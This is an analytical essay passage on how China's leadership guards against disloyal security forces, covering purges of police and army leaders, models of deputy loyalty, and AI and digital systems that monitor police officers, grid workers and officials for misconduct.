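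China has eased the trade-off but still faces it. The Party has good intelligence on the public and has kept the police away from the forces best placed to stage a coup, but only Xi has clear authority over all of them. It is hard to say more because neither part of this arrangement has faced a severe public test since 1989. Alexander Dukalskis warns against inferring Chinese leaders' fears from how they repress people, since repression has many causes.

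### The danger of a single coordinator

Whoever coordinates the divided services may become the new threat. Park Chung-hee's divided services did not protect him from the KCIA's director, who shot him dead in October 1979. The government then let Chun, head of the army's security command, lead the investigation, which gave him authority over the other intelligence services. Within seven weeks he had used that position and some friendly troops to seize control of the army, and he went on to take over the country.

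The Soviet leadership faced a similar danger after Stalin died. Stalin had dismissed one secret police chief after another. Thomson uses this pattern in *Watching the Watchers* to illustrate the basic problem of authoritarian rule. In March 1953 Lavrentiy Beria merged the police and state security into one ministry under himself. When his colleagues decided to arrest him that June, they had to bring army officers into the Kremlin because Beria's men guarded it.

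China's political-legal chief is less dangerous to the leader than Beria was because he commands no troops or bodyguards. The director of the Party's General Office may be better placed to threaten the leader. Cai Qi took that post in 2023 while sitting on the Standing Committee, and no one had held both positions since the Mao era. Greitens reported that year that he was thought to oversee the Central Guard Bureau. He had also been a deputy director of the National Security Commission's office. He has access to the leaders and probably influence over their guards, but other people head the army and the police.

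Xi himself holds the greatest concentration of power, since he leads the Party, the Military Commission and the National Security Commission. This protects him from his subordinates, but his colleagues have little protection from him. It also makes his absence dangerous. If he died suddenly, nobody else would have established authority over the army, the police and the guards, and the first person to get it would be in Chun's position at the end of 1979.

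## Purges: what they fix and what they damage

A purge is the forced removal of officials, such as security chiefs, because the ruler sees them as a threat or no longer trusts them. Rotation is a milder measure that moves an officer to another post, usually at a similar rank, before he can build a following. Retirement follows a rule about age or length of service, and ordinary anti-corruption work punishes officials who steal, regardless of their connections.

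Purges are hard to distinguish from other personnel changes. Baturo and Olar point out that researchers often lump them together with reshuffles, although a minister who moves to another ministry may have lost nothing. In China, nearly every purge also takes the form of a corruption case. To tell whether an officer was removed for stealing or because he was distrusted, outsiders would have to know whether a trusted officer who had stolen the same amount would have kept his job, and they rarely know that.

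### What a ruler gains and risks

An official's power depends partly on the people he has promoted, so a purge usually reaches them too. Ma Xingrui, a former Party secretary of Xinjiang, was the third sitting Politburo member to be purged since 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026). The authorities announced a case against his former chief of staff in March 2026, opened one against Ma in April and expelled him from the Party in July. They also investigated several officials who were promoted in Xinjiang while he ran it. These cases broke up a network, but investigators looking only for bribery would probably have reached the same people.

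A purge may also deter opponents. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) studied non-democracies from 1969 to 2003 and found that civil conflict was less likely to recur where the ruler had purged high-ranking officers. They argue that a purge shows opponents that the regime can find and remove its enemies. The finding concerns countries that had recently had a civil war, so it may not apply to a stable one-party state.

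The same display can frighten loyal officials. According to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, executions may signal strength but alarm the surviving elites, while demotion frightens them less but may look weak. Prison is a compromise, and Political Violence at Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* reports that dictators tend to imprison dangerous elites instead of executing them.

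Purges also remove skilled people, and how much this matters depends on the job. An army that loses its best planners may lose a war, whereas clearing protesters from a street takes less expertise. Secret police may lose informants too, because informants often trust one particular officer and may stop talking when he is purged.

### Egorov and Sonin on capable deputies

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), explain why a ruler might want to remove his ablest people even if they have done nothing wrong. A competent deputy is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler will succeed, so he can stay loyal while the ruler is strong and betray him once the ruler is weak. A mediocre deputy cannot tell the difference, so the ruler can keep him loyal more easily. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially vulnerable ones, give up competence for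 loyalty.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deputy discovers a plot. Half of all plots are strong and half are weak. With his help, a strong plot has an 80 per cent chance of success and a weak one has a 20 per cent chance. If he stays loyal, the plot fails and he keeps a job worth 0.6 to him. If he joins, he gets a position worth 1 if the plot succeeds and nothing if it fails.

The mediocre deputy knows only that the average plot has a 50 per cent chance of success, so joining is worth 0.5 to him and he stays loyal. The competent deputy can tell strong plots from weak ones. He joins the strong ones and exposes the rest, so his ruler loses power in 40 per cent of plots.

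Now suppose the ruler purges several other deputies, and this one thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of being next. His job is now worth only 0.42 to him.

| | Staying loyal | Joining a strong plot | Joining a weak plot | Joining without knowing which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purge | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The purge only frightens him | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The purge also halves plotters' chances | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

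If the purge only frightens people, even the mediocre deputy joins every plot he hears about, which makes him more dangerous than the competent one. If it also removes enough potential plotters to halve a plot's chance of success, both deputies stay loyal. So a purge makes the ruler safer only if it weakens plotters more than it frightens everyone else.

The ruler could try to calm the survivors by promising that the purge is over, but nobody can hold him to it.

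Egorov and Sonin's conclusion seems to contradict McMahon and Slantchev's finding that rulers want able generals, but the two models deal with different kinds of competence. McMahon and Slantchev's able general is good at fighting, which helps the ruler as long as the enemy is dangerous, while Egorov and Sonin's able deputy is good at assessing the situation. The models agree on the danger of superior knowledge, since McMahon and Slantchev also found that a general who knows more than the ruler is dangerous.

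### When rulers purge and whether they last longer

Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that rulers purge when their rivals are temporarily too weak to stage a coup, not when the danger of a coup is greatest.

Such an opportunity often follows a coup, whether it succeeds or fails. Sudduth's doctoral thesis, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, explains that a coup changes what members of the elite expect of one another, so for a while they find it harder to act together. The thesis found strong support for this in data on 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. Timoneda and Chin likewise find that dictators' personal power can rise very quickly after a failed coup, which gives them both a motive and a chance to concentrate power.

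Purges are also fairly common. Sudduth's later dataset, *Purging Militaries*, lists 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005, or nearly two per leader.

The evidence on whether purges work is thinner. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, studied leaders who survived a coup attempt. They expected leaders who purged their rivals to stay in power longer, and the most severe purges to help most. Goldring and Matthews (2024), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, cite the study as initial evidence that purges lengthen a ruler's time in office.

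If Sudduth is right about timing, though, rulers who purge would tend to last longer even if purges did nothing. Take 100 secure rulers, of whom 10 per cent will fall within five years, and 100 insecure ones, of whom 40 per cent will. Suppose 80 of the secure rulers purge but only 20 of the insecure ones dare to. Then 16 per cent of the rulers who purged will fall, compared with 34 per cent of those who did not. Easton and Siverson reduce this problem by comparing only leaders who have just survived a coup attempt, but some of those leaders will still have been much stronger than others.

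### Three police leaders

Xi Jinping has never faced a known coup attempt, and he has purged the police repeatedly. Senior police officials imprisoned since Zhou Yongkang include Meng Hongwei, Sun Lijun and Fu Zhenghua.

| Official | Security posts | Bribes | Other crimes | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng Hongwei | Vice-minister of public security, president of Interpol | 14.46 million yuan | None | 13½ years, January 2020 |
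| Sun Lijun | Vice-minister of public security | 646 million yuan | Stock-market manipulation, illegal possession of guns | Suspended death sentence, September 2022 |
| Fu Zhenghua | Vice-minister of public security, then minister of justice | 117 million yuan | Bending the law to protect his brother | Suspended death sentence, September 2022 |

Under a suspended death sentence, the court spares the prisoner if he commits no further serious crime for two years. The court ordered that Sun's and Fu's sentences then become life imprisonment without parole.

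Meng disappeared in September 2018 on a trip to China from France, where Interpol has its headquarters. The Party accused him of corruption and of refusing to carry out its decisions. He pleaded guilty to bribery, but his wife, who stayed in France, says the case was political. Outsiders have little means of checking either account because the system is closed.

The case against Sun looks most like a purge. When the Party expelled him in September 2021, it accused him of excessive political ambition, building a clique to control important departments, and keeping secret documents. Several police officials from different parts of the country fell with him. In a television documentary that the discipline inspectors helped make, Sun described how one of these police officials, Wang Like, who wanted help with promotion, regularly brought him about 300,000 dollars in a seafood box.

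If that account is true, it shows how corruption can become a political threat. A police chief who sells promotions makes money and fills the force with people who owe him their jobs. He may have no plans against the leader, but he now has some of what he would need to move against him. But the authorities have published no evidence that Sun planned a coup.

Fu had reportedly helped to investigate Zhou, and the Party later accused him of joining Sun's clique. Some observers have speculated that he knew too much about the leadership. His career shows that helping to carry out one purge does not protect an official from a later one.

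A court sentenced Fu and Sun on consecutive days, in the same week other courts sentenced former police chiefs of Shanghai, Chongqing and Shanxi. The Party Congress that gave Xi a third term opened less than a month later. The leadership may have timed the sentences as a warning, or it may have wanted to finish the cases before the congress.

### The rectification campaign of 2020 to 2022

In July 2020, three months after Sun's fall, Chen Yixin announced a campaign against misconduct in the whole political-legal system. He compared it to the Yan'an rectification of the 1940s, in which Mao consolidated his control of the Party. After pilots in a few places, the campaign covered cities and counties in the first half of 2021, then the provinces and central agencies.

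Officers studied Party doctrine, wrote accounts of their own misconduct and answered questions about a list of common abuses. These included interfering in other officers' cases, running businesses on the side and arranging unlawful parole. The authorities promised leniency to officers who confessed and harsh punishment for those who did not. By June 2021 more than 12,000 had turned themselves in.

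According to official totals, by the end of July 2021 the authorities had disciplined about 178,000 of the sector's 2.7 million people (6.6 per cent), opened formal investigations into about 49,000 (1.8 per cent) and put nearly 2,900 in *liuzhi* custody (about 0.1 per cent). At least seven in ten of those disciplined faced no formal investigation, so most penalties were probably light.

For most officers, this was closer to an anti-corruption drive with loyalty training than to a purge. It also eased a usual problem for the leadership, since officers who expect leniency have a reason to tell their superiors what they would normally hide. But an officer can still confess to something small to protect a bigger secret, and a bureau that reports few offenders may be either honest or good at covering up.

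### The army since 2023

Xi has removed far more top military leaders than top police leaders. His first round of military purges, from 2014 to 2016, removed more than fifty serving officers ranked major general or above, according to Wuthnow in *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* Many of them owed their posts to earlier leaders. Many of those removed in the round that began in the summer of 2023 were Xi's own appointees. That round started in the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, and in the department that buys weapons. It then spread to two former defence ministers and to Miao Hua, who managed promotions.

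Up to that point, Wuthnow thought, Xi had purged selectively and had rarely dismissed operational commanders. But by February 2026, Wuthnow was citing an American count of 43 generals and admirals purged since July 2023, 29 of whom had held senior operational commands (*The Danger in the Middle*, 2026). Of the six officers Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in October 2022, only Zhang Shengmin was left.

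General Zhang Youxia was the most important officer purged. He was Xi's deputy on the commission and perhaps his closest military adviser, and Xi had kept him on past the normal retirement age in 2022. In January 2026, investigators opened cases against him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The Politburo approved their expulsion from the Party on 21 September. The official statement, in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), accuses both of forming cliques, being disloyal and dishonest to the Party, and taking bribes to help others win promotion. The cases then went to military prosecutors.

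The longer Chinese text from Xinhua describes their political and economic problems as intertwined. It gives no sum of money, names no other clique members and mentions no plot. Claims that Zhang planned to overthrow Xi, or that he lost an argument about Taiwan, are speculation. The statement is consistent with Zhang having sold promotions and become too powerful in the process, but also with his being innocent and Xi wanting to remove him.

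The damage to the army is clearer than the motive for the purges. Zhang and Liu both had combat experience, which is rare in an army that has not fought a major war since 1979. Wuthnow argued in February that the Central Military Commission had stopped functioning and that China would have no high command if war broke out the next day. Xi will also struggle to choose replacements, because many of the best candidates worked closely with the men he has removed, and the purges also hit the offices that vet officers for him.

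Wuthnow expects much of this damage to be temporary. Younger officers tend to be better educated and have more experience of operations that combine the army, navy and air force. The lasting problem may be that they are less willing to argue with Xi. If he asks whether an invasion would succeed, they may be too confident or too frightened to warn him. The same fear could stop a commander from telling him that troops were reluctant to fire on a crowd.

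The purges also left the army in charge of investigating itself. Xi has relied on the army's own inspectors, under Zhang Shengmin, and on military auditors and prosecutors. Stalin, by contrast, sent his secret police to purge the Red Army in the 1930s, and removed almost every army, corps and division commander. Xi's approach avoids giving the police power over the army, which would undo much of the benefit of keeping the two apart. But it leaves officers judging colleagues they may have known for decades. In the police, the inspectors come from outside.

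### Choosing loyal officers in the first place

A ruler who chose officers well would have less need to purge them. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) examines how Chinese leaders choose, using more than 10,000 appointments of 1,231 army officers. The main analysis covers 674 senior officers from 1978 to 2019. It counts an officer as tied to a leader if the officer served in a military region while the leader held certain military posts there, as Xi did in Fujian and Zhejiang.

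About 21 per cent of officers without such a tie became full members of the Party's Central Committee, the body of about 200 people below the Politburo. Officers with a tie were nearly twice as likely to do so, a difference of 19 percentage points. Combat experience made a difference of 31 points and a college or military-academy education 13. After Mattingly controlled for age, decade and other factors, the differences were 15 points for a tie, 24 for combat experience and 9 for education. Mattingly stresses loyalty, but by these figures combat experience mattered at least as much.

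Mattingly also argues that the balance shifts with the threat. Around the protests and leadership splits of 1987 to 1989, and again around Bo Xilai's fall in 2012, the share of generals on the Central Committee with ties to a top leader rose from 21 to 39 per cent. When tension over Taiwan grew from the late 1990s, the share with combat experience rose from 6 to 23 per cent. Mattingly reasons that suppressing unarmed protesters requires obedient officers but little military skill, while fighting the United States would require a great deal of skill.

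Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced Mattingly's main results. But when they defined periods of domestic threat from the data instead of using Mattingly's choice of years, the estimates changed in size and sometimes in direction. The results for foreign threats held up better. Mattingly has published a reply. There are only two periods of domestic threat to work from, so some fragility is unsurprising. The finding that ties help officers win promotion is better supported than the claim that they help more in a crisis.

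Personal ties are a poor guarantee of loyalty. Wuthnow points out that two men who served in the same province may hardly have known each other. Miao Hua came from an army unit in Fujian with a reputation for loyalty to Xi but was still purged.

Zhong Shaojun had a much closer connection. He was a civilian aide whom Xi brought into the army to help run the office that controls access to the Military Commission's leaders. Wuthnow thought Zhong might later join the commission. Zhong and Fang Yongxiang, his reported successor in the office, were among the officers whose expulsion the Central Committee confirmed in October 2026. If Xi could not rely on the men who controlled access to him, a weak measure of friendship does not fully explain the problem.

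### The October 2026 plenum

The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and adopted a resolution on "full and rigorous Party self-governance", the Party's term for discipline within its ranks. Xinhua's official *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) credits Xi's leadership with removing serious dangers hidden in the Party, the state and the military. Xinhua's Chinese text also calls for tighter rules on how the heads of organisations use their power, and for better ways to judge officials' commitment to the Party.

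*China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that 279 full and alternate members of the Central Committee attended its meeting, down from 315 a year earlier and the fewest in decades. Chen Gang, a researcher in Singapore, estimates that the Party has expelled about a fifth of the full members it chose in 2022. The meeting confirmed 33 expulsions, 16 of which came from the army's investigators. Two of the officers had helped control other enforcers: Wang Renhua oversaw the army's courts and prosecutors, and Zhang Hongbing was political commissar of the People's Armed Police.

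The meeting also promoted Zhang Shengmin, who had managed the army's purges, to the Politburo. He was already the only officer left on the Military Commission. The purges have therefore made him much more important, and have made Xi depend on him more than on anyone else to report trouble in the army.

Stricter discipline may make civilian officials less useful too, and a campaign against empty paperwork can produce more of it. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that officials are punished both for mistakes and for doing nothing, so they document everything and report the numbers their superiors want.

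### The police ministry at the end of 2026

Wang Xiaohong explained the plenum to the police on 5 November, in an address that more than 10,000 people attended in person or by video, according to Xinhua. He told them to face their problems, turn the blade on themselves and keep up strict control of both the Party and the police. He named no new targets. Wang and the heads of state security and the political-legal commission have kept their posts, so the leadership of the police looks much more stable than that of the army.

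Turnover just below the minister has been high, but much of it has ordinary causes, so a count of departures would make it look like a purge. On 27 November the government made Lü Wuqin a vice-minister, seven months after he became an assistant minister, according to *人事观察｜七个月两度履新 59岁吕武钦任公安部副部长* (2026), an article from the Chinese news organisation Caixin (财新网). He is 59 and has run the ministry's audit and publicity bureaus, among others. Tan Quan, another assistant minister, moved to a post in Chongqing in July, two months after the city's police chief died of a sudden illness. Sichuan province also needed a new police chief because the last one had died.

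Ye Hanbing, a former police chief of Sichuan, was awaiting trial in April. On 6 December, discipline inspectors announced an investigation of Meng Qingfeng, a vice-minister of public security from 2015 to 2020. According to 新黄河's *公安部原副部长孟庆丰退休6年后被查* (2026), Meng spent his early career in the Zhejiang police and was a deputy head of the provincial force while Xi ran the province. He later took charge of the ministry's economic crime bureau, led the police investigation of the 2015 stock-market crash, and helped lead "Fox Hunt", a campaign to bring back suspects who had fled abroad.

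The inspectors have said only that they suspect him of serious violations of discipline and law. He left office more than six years ago and commands nobody, so he is unlikely to have been targeted as an immediate threat. Corruption is a more plausible reason, since he had spent years deciding which financiers to investigate. Serving officers can also learn from the case that retirement will not protect them. That may discourage theft, but it gives officers who have already stolen a reason to worry about who will rule after they retire.

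### Why Xi purges his own appointees

By 2026 Xi had led the Party for 14 years, and most of the people he was removing owed their positions to him. Chen Gang sees the plenum's approval of so many expulsions as evidence that the Party as a whole supports Xi's campaign. Sudduth's theory also suggests that Xi was in a strong position, because a ruler who could arrest his top general without visible resistance probably had little to fear from the army at the time. But strength explains only why Xi could carry out the purges, since a strong ruler could also have left these men in place.

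Others see the purges as a sign of distrust. Han Yong Hong, a commentator quoted in The Week's *Empty seats in the Great Hall* (2026), argues that Xi has concentrated extraordinary power but has struggled to win genuine loyalty. Xi himself has complained about "two-faced" officials who praise the leadership's orders and then ignore them. Purges can make this distrust worse, because everyone who worked with a disgraced general becomes a suspect and fear produces the empty praise that Wintrobe described.

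The Party attributes the purges to corruption, and there is good reason to take that explanation seriously. The 2023 purges began among officers who bought weapons and spread to those who controlled promotions, which is where bribes are most valuable. Chen Gang notes that the expelled Central Committee members had already come through Xi's first ten years of anti-corruption work. Either the vetting missed a great deal, or they became corrupt after passing it.

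Corruption seems to explain why there were so many possible targets, and politics seems to explain why Xi chose some of them when he did. Zhang Youxia ran the army's weapons-buying department until 2017, and Li Shangfu ran it after him. Li lost his job as defence minister in 2023 as officials investigated the department, but Zhang kept his own post for more than two years longer. The more likely explanation is that Xi protected Zhang until he stopped trusting him, but investigators may have needed that time to find evidence. No public document shows which explanation is right.

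The purges also don't prove that Xi chose badly. An aide with no following is safe to promote, but a few years in charge of appointments or access to the leader will give him one. He may also learn enough to judge when the leader is weak. Whoever replaces him will get the same powers, and in the army will still answer to inspectors who are themselves in the military, so Xi will probably purge some of the replacements too.

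## Technology that watches the enforcers

A purge often comes years after the misconduct began, when the officer has already built a following or hidden the stolen money. Enforcer monitoring, the use of technology to watch the people who carry out repression, could let a ruler catch misconduct within days and correct it with a warning or a fine. It is well suited to catching officers who skip their duties and can catch some who steal, but it is much less useful against officers who might abandon or overthrow the ruler.

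### How detection deters

An officer deciding whether to skip a patrol can compare what he gains with what he expects to lose, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If skipping is worth 10 to him and the penalty is 50, he will do the patrol when the chance of detection is above 20 per cent, since 20 per cent of 50 is 10.

A heavier penalty would also deter him, but only if he has something to lose. A neighbourhood worker on a short contract, whose job is worth only 12 to her, will skip the same patrol unless the chance of detection is above 83 per cent.

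AI can raise the chance of detection because it can check more work than a supervisor has time to read. Suppose a supervisor reads one case file in ten and never misses a fault. An officer who cuts corners then has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, which is too low to deter him. Software that reads every file and finds only 60 per cent of the faults should deter him easily, but only if someone acts on the alerts. If supervisors follow up a quarter of them, the chance of punishment drops to 15 per cent and he cuts corners again.

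### Zhang's two-layer panopticon

Chinese cities divide neighbourhoods into small areas called grids and employ grid workers to monitor households and mediate disputes. The work is tedious, and intervening in angry disputes can be risky, so workers are tempted to shirk. The Diplomat (2023) describes similar behaviour by guards at passenger checkpoints, who barely looked into opened bags and hurried everyone past the scanners at rush hour.

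Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, argues that the Chinese government has solved this problem by watching its own frontline workers as well as the public. Zhang calls this a "two-layer panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. Grid workers must carry smartphones that track their movements, and they upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol, according to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, a summary of the research by Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center. Cities also use body cameras and AI-powered "smart platforms". These tools let managers check whether workers file accurate reports and respond to risks, and then reward or punish them.

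Zhang's team tested the theory on 51,611 government procurement contracts, which cover tools for watching both workers and citizens. Protests fell by a statistically significant amount in cities that monitored their grid workers digitally. Zhang finds that each kind of surveillance can reduce protest without the other, and thinks they may also reinforce each other.

Brown's summary doesn't give the size of the fall, and a statistically significant effect can still be small. Cities also choose when to buy these tools, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A city might buy tracking software after a year with unusually many protests, when the next year would probably have been quieter anyway. A new Party secretary who worries about stability might buy the software and hire more police at the same time. A contract shows that a city paid for a system, but officials may not be using it.

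Research on surveillance of the public gives Zhang's argument some indirect support. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a little further away. Cities that had bought facial recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The paper attributes this to the authorities using facial recognition to find organisers early. Somebody still has to visit those organisers, and Zhang's monitoring is meant to ensure that the visit happens. But both studies measure technology partly by what cities bought. Cities that spend heavily on one kind of security technology probably spend heavily on others,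 so the two findings may overlap.

Zhang thinks rulers like monitoring their workers because it is cheaper than mass surveillance and the public accepts it more readily. The advantage in public acceptance may be modest in China, where support for surveillance in general is strong, according to Guo's *Under Watchful Eyes*.

The monitored workers often have insecure jobs. *Exploring Shenzhen's state gig economy* (2026), from the University of Bonn's CASSIS research centre, describes grid work in Shenzhen as a public-sector version of app-based delivery work. An app sends out small tasks, managers measure performance against targets, and many workers are on temporary contracts. This is almost the opposite of rewarding a police chief with a seat on the provincial leadership team. The city spends less on rewards and relies on monitoring by phone, but its workers have little personal reason to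 care whether the regime survives.

Targets also change what the workers do. A phone can show that a worker stood outside an apartment block for ten minutes, but not whether she learned anything from the tenants. If her pay depends on patrols and photographs, she has good reason to spend more time on those and less on the conversations that would tell her about a planned protest.

### AI in police case files

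China's monitoring of its police concentrates on case files. In August 2020, a month after the Party announced its rectification campaign, the central political-legal commission said it would build an automated system to find procedural violations by police, prosecutors and judges. It also planned to use machine learning to look for abnormal verdicts and sentences, as Ho reported in *China plans hi-tech supervision of police officers and judges*.

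By November 2025 police had more than 1.3 million body cameras, about two for every three uniformed officers. The Ministry of Public Security also required officers to enter all case information into a single system that automatically detects delayed or unregistered cases, according to *Exercise of police powers to be monitored to help enforcement* (Yang, 2025). The ministry credits its reforms, which included sending about 89,000 legal officers to local stations, with a 71 per cent fall in 2024 in cases where prosecutors had to supervise how police filed them. The police may have made fewer mistakes, or prosecutors may have checked less closely, and the figure comes from the ministry whose officers the prosecutors supervise.

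The Shanghai police have published unusually detailed plans. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *上海市公安局执法办案管理系统（2026年升级改造）*, a set of requirements for upgrading its case-handling system, asks for three AI agents built on a large language model to supervise officers:

- The case-filing agent checks whether officers open cases properly, especially fraud cases and those involving companies.
- The property agent looks for unlawful seizures and freezing of assets, estimates the harm to the company and tries to identify enforcement for profit.
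- The agent for particular cases, such as gambling, looks for officers who downgrade an offence or impose a fine when they should send the suspect for prosecution.

These resemble the abuses that Miao and colleagues found in cities where one person ran both the police and the political-legal committee. The plans therefore target capture as well as laziness.

The system uses simpler rules to catch ordinary shirking. It is to raise an alarm when officers open a case but do not investigate it, question someone in an unusual place, or leave a lawyer's request unanswered. For traffic accidents, it counts the steps an officer has completed. If the officer has completed too few after a set time, the system sends a warning, and the officer must finish the work or explain the delay. A supervising department then reviews the case and records any violation.

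Such checks work best when the officer does not control the original record. An emergency call is recorded before any officer decides what to do about it, so software can compare calls with registered cases. A complaint made in person at a station is easier to ignore because the desk officer enters it by hand. If he sends the person away without entering it, there may be no record for the software to check.

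Other systems track officers' movements. In June 2026 the Pudong branch of the Shanghai police invited bids for a 16.5 million yuan early-warning system. Most of the system concerns crime and patrols, but its modules include "officer footprint management", officers' leave and travel, and risks from irregular patrols. Both Shanghai documents are good evidence of what the police want to buy, but not of whether officers behave better once the systems are running.

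### Auditing officials for the discipline inspectors

The inspectors mainly want to track money. Their annual meeting in January 2026 called for a digital supervision system, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026). *Swatting Flies & Caging Tigers* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) reports that the inspectors want algorithms to trace flows of capital, shareholdings and family ties across government departments. Such a search might reveal a bribe paid to an official's son, as in Zhou Yongkang's case, even if the official's own accounts look clean.

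Investigators have already caught people with these tools. Kam's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025) describes how inspectors in Suihua, a city in Heilongjiang, used the Chinese language model DeepSeek in March 2025 to find fraudulent claims for old-age subsidies. In Zhejiang, an AI system that analyses public tenders led investigators to several cases of bribery and bid-rigging, including one involving an official named Feng Jiang, according to *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. In February 2026 Beijing issued guidelines for wider use of AI in tendering, Reuters reported in *China to Deploy AI to Detect Corruption in Bidding on Public Projects* (2026).

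In *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, the commentator Jeff Xiong describes how Feng, who managed construction for a city's state assets, wrote tenders with technical requirements that only his preferred company could meet. The software detected that one of 26 bidders for a lighting project had scored far above average without obviously better qualifications. Xiong says that such systems in Zhejiang have produced 198,000 red alerts, 73 per cent of which officials verified, and have recovered 1.4 billion yuan. That implies about 145,000 verified problems, most of them presumably much less serious than Feng's.

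None of these cases involved a police officer. Similar software could check police contracts for cameras and vehicles, where there are documents to compare. It would be less effective against cash payments, such as protection money or the dollars that Sun Lijun said a colleague brought him in a seafood box. Dragu and Gieczewski's model assumes that a ruler cannot see what security officers steal, which is still fairly realistic for cash bribes.

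These tools are also harder to use inside the inspectorate than the success stories suggest. Wang Lehang and Li Hongquan (2026), writing in a Chinese university journal, find that digital tools often fail to become part of inspectors' everyday work. Digital rules conflict with how organisations actually work, which worsens the barriers between organisations.

### Why disloyalty is harder to detect

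Shirking happens every day, so managers can punish it and learn how to spot it, but a commander may face only one real test of loyalty in his career. Years of punctual patrols show that he follows orders when it is safe, but reveal little about whether he would order his men to shoot at a crowd.

When an officer refuses an order, whether the regime will survive to punish him matters more than whether it can detect the refusal. Xu Qinxian's superiors knew of his refusal at once in 1989 because he told them he would not lead his troops into Beijing. Suppose an officer gains 10 from disobeying and faces a penalty of 50. Even if detection is certain, he will obey only if he thinks the regime has more than a 20 per cent chance of surviving to punish him. If he also fears that a new government would put him on trial for shooting, disobeying might be worth 30, and he will obey only if he puts the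 regime's chance of survival above 60 per cent.

Monitoring can still help a ruler during a crisis. Live location data would show which units had stopped moving, so the ruler could replace a hesitant commander before others copied him. But Paine's model suggests that the officers most likely to stand aside are those who expect to do well under the next government, and tracking them would not change that expectation.

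A coup is different because the ruler has to discover it beforehand. Phone records and unusual meetings could expose plotters who need to recruit many people, but they would reveal less about a small group whose members already work together. When Hua Guofeng had his rivals arrested in October 1976, the guards were in the leadership compound, where they were stationed. Jiang Qing, one of the rivals, was at her residence, and the others had come for what they thought was a meeting. Location data from that evening would have looked normal until the arrests began.

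### Looking for three plotters among 3,000 officers

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that predictive surveillance gives autocrats a "calibration dilemma". Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it flags someone. A lower threshold flags more real opponents but also more innocent people, and a higher one flags fewer of both. The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people.

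Anastasopoulos and Lian write about the public, but the arithmetic also applies to officers. Suppose a ruler screens 3,000 officers, three of whom are plotting against him. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time about both plotters and loyal officers will probably flag all three plotters, along with about 30 loyal officers. The other rows in the table use invented error rates to show how the results change when the ruler moves the threshold.

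| Threshold | Loyal officers flagged | Plotters caught, on average | Chance that a flagged officer is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 10% of loyal officers and all plotters) | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Middle (99% accurate) | 30 | 3 | 9% |
| High (flags 0.1% of loyal officers and half of plotters) | 3 | 1.5 | 33% |

False alarms are easier to handle in a search of officers than in a search of the whole population. No police force can properly investigate 10,000 people at once, but discipline inspectors could investigate 33 officers, and a ruthless ruler could dismiss them all. However, the 30 loyal officers might find out that they are under suspicion, and an officer who expects to lose his job has less reason to stay loyal, as in Egorov and Sonin's account of purges. The search may therefore add more plotters than it identifies.

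Assuming 99 per cent accuracy is also very generous. Fraud detection systems learn from thousands of past frauds, but China has had no confirmed coup attempt in decades for a system to learn from. Plotters who know about the system will leave their phones at home, and it may instead flag loyal officers with odd habits.

Corruption is easier to detect than plotting because it is more common. If 200 of 1,000 public tenders were rigged, a system that was 90 per cent accurate would flag 180 rigged tenders and 80 honest ones, so 69 per cent of its alerts would be correct. That is close to the rate Xiong gives for Zhejiang and far higher than the 9 per cent for the more accurate system used to detect plotters.

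Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. Arithmetically, this seems too strong, because a system that was 99.99 per cent accurate would probably flag none of the loyal officers. But a ruler could not tell whether he had such a system, because three plotters are far too few to test it on. Such accuracy would also require evidence of intentions that an officer may not have formed yet. More usefully for a ruler, the two also observe that AI is much better at checking a person whom the state already suspects than at finding new suspects. If an informer names a general, software can quickly work out whom the general has met and which officers owe him their promotions.

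### Who watches the people who run the monitoring?

The legal affairs corps of the Shanghai police is responsible for the city's new case-handling system. Its staff know how police work is done, so they can tell whether an excuse is plausible. But they belong to the same bureau as the officers they supervise, and a scandal would embarrass their own chief. The plans partly address this conflict of interest by sending data on cases involving companies to the ministry. A local chief will find it harder to hide those cases from Beijing, though the ministry may also prefer to keep bad news about the police from the rest of the leadership.

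Monitoring can make false reports look more reliable. A leader who distrusts a police chief's written report may believe the same false claim when it appears as a number on a dashboard. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials will suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. Companies selling the software also have reasons to play down its errors.

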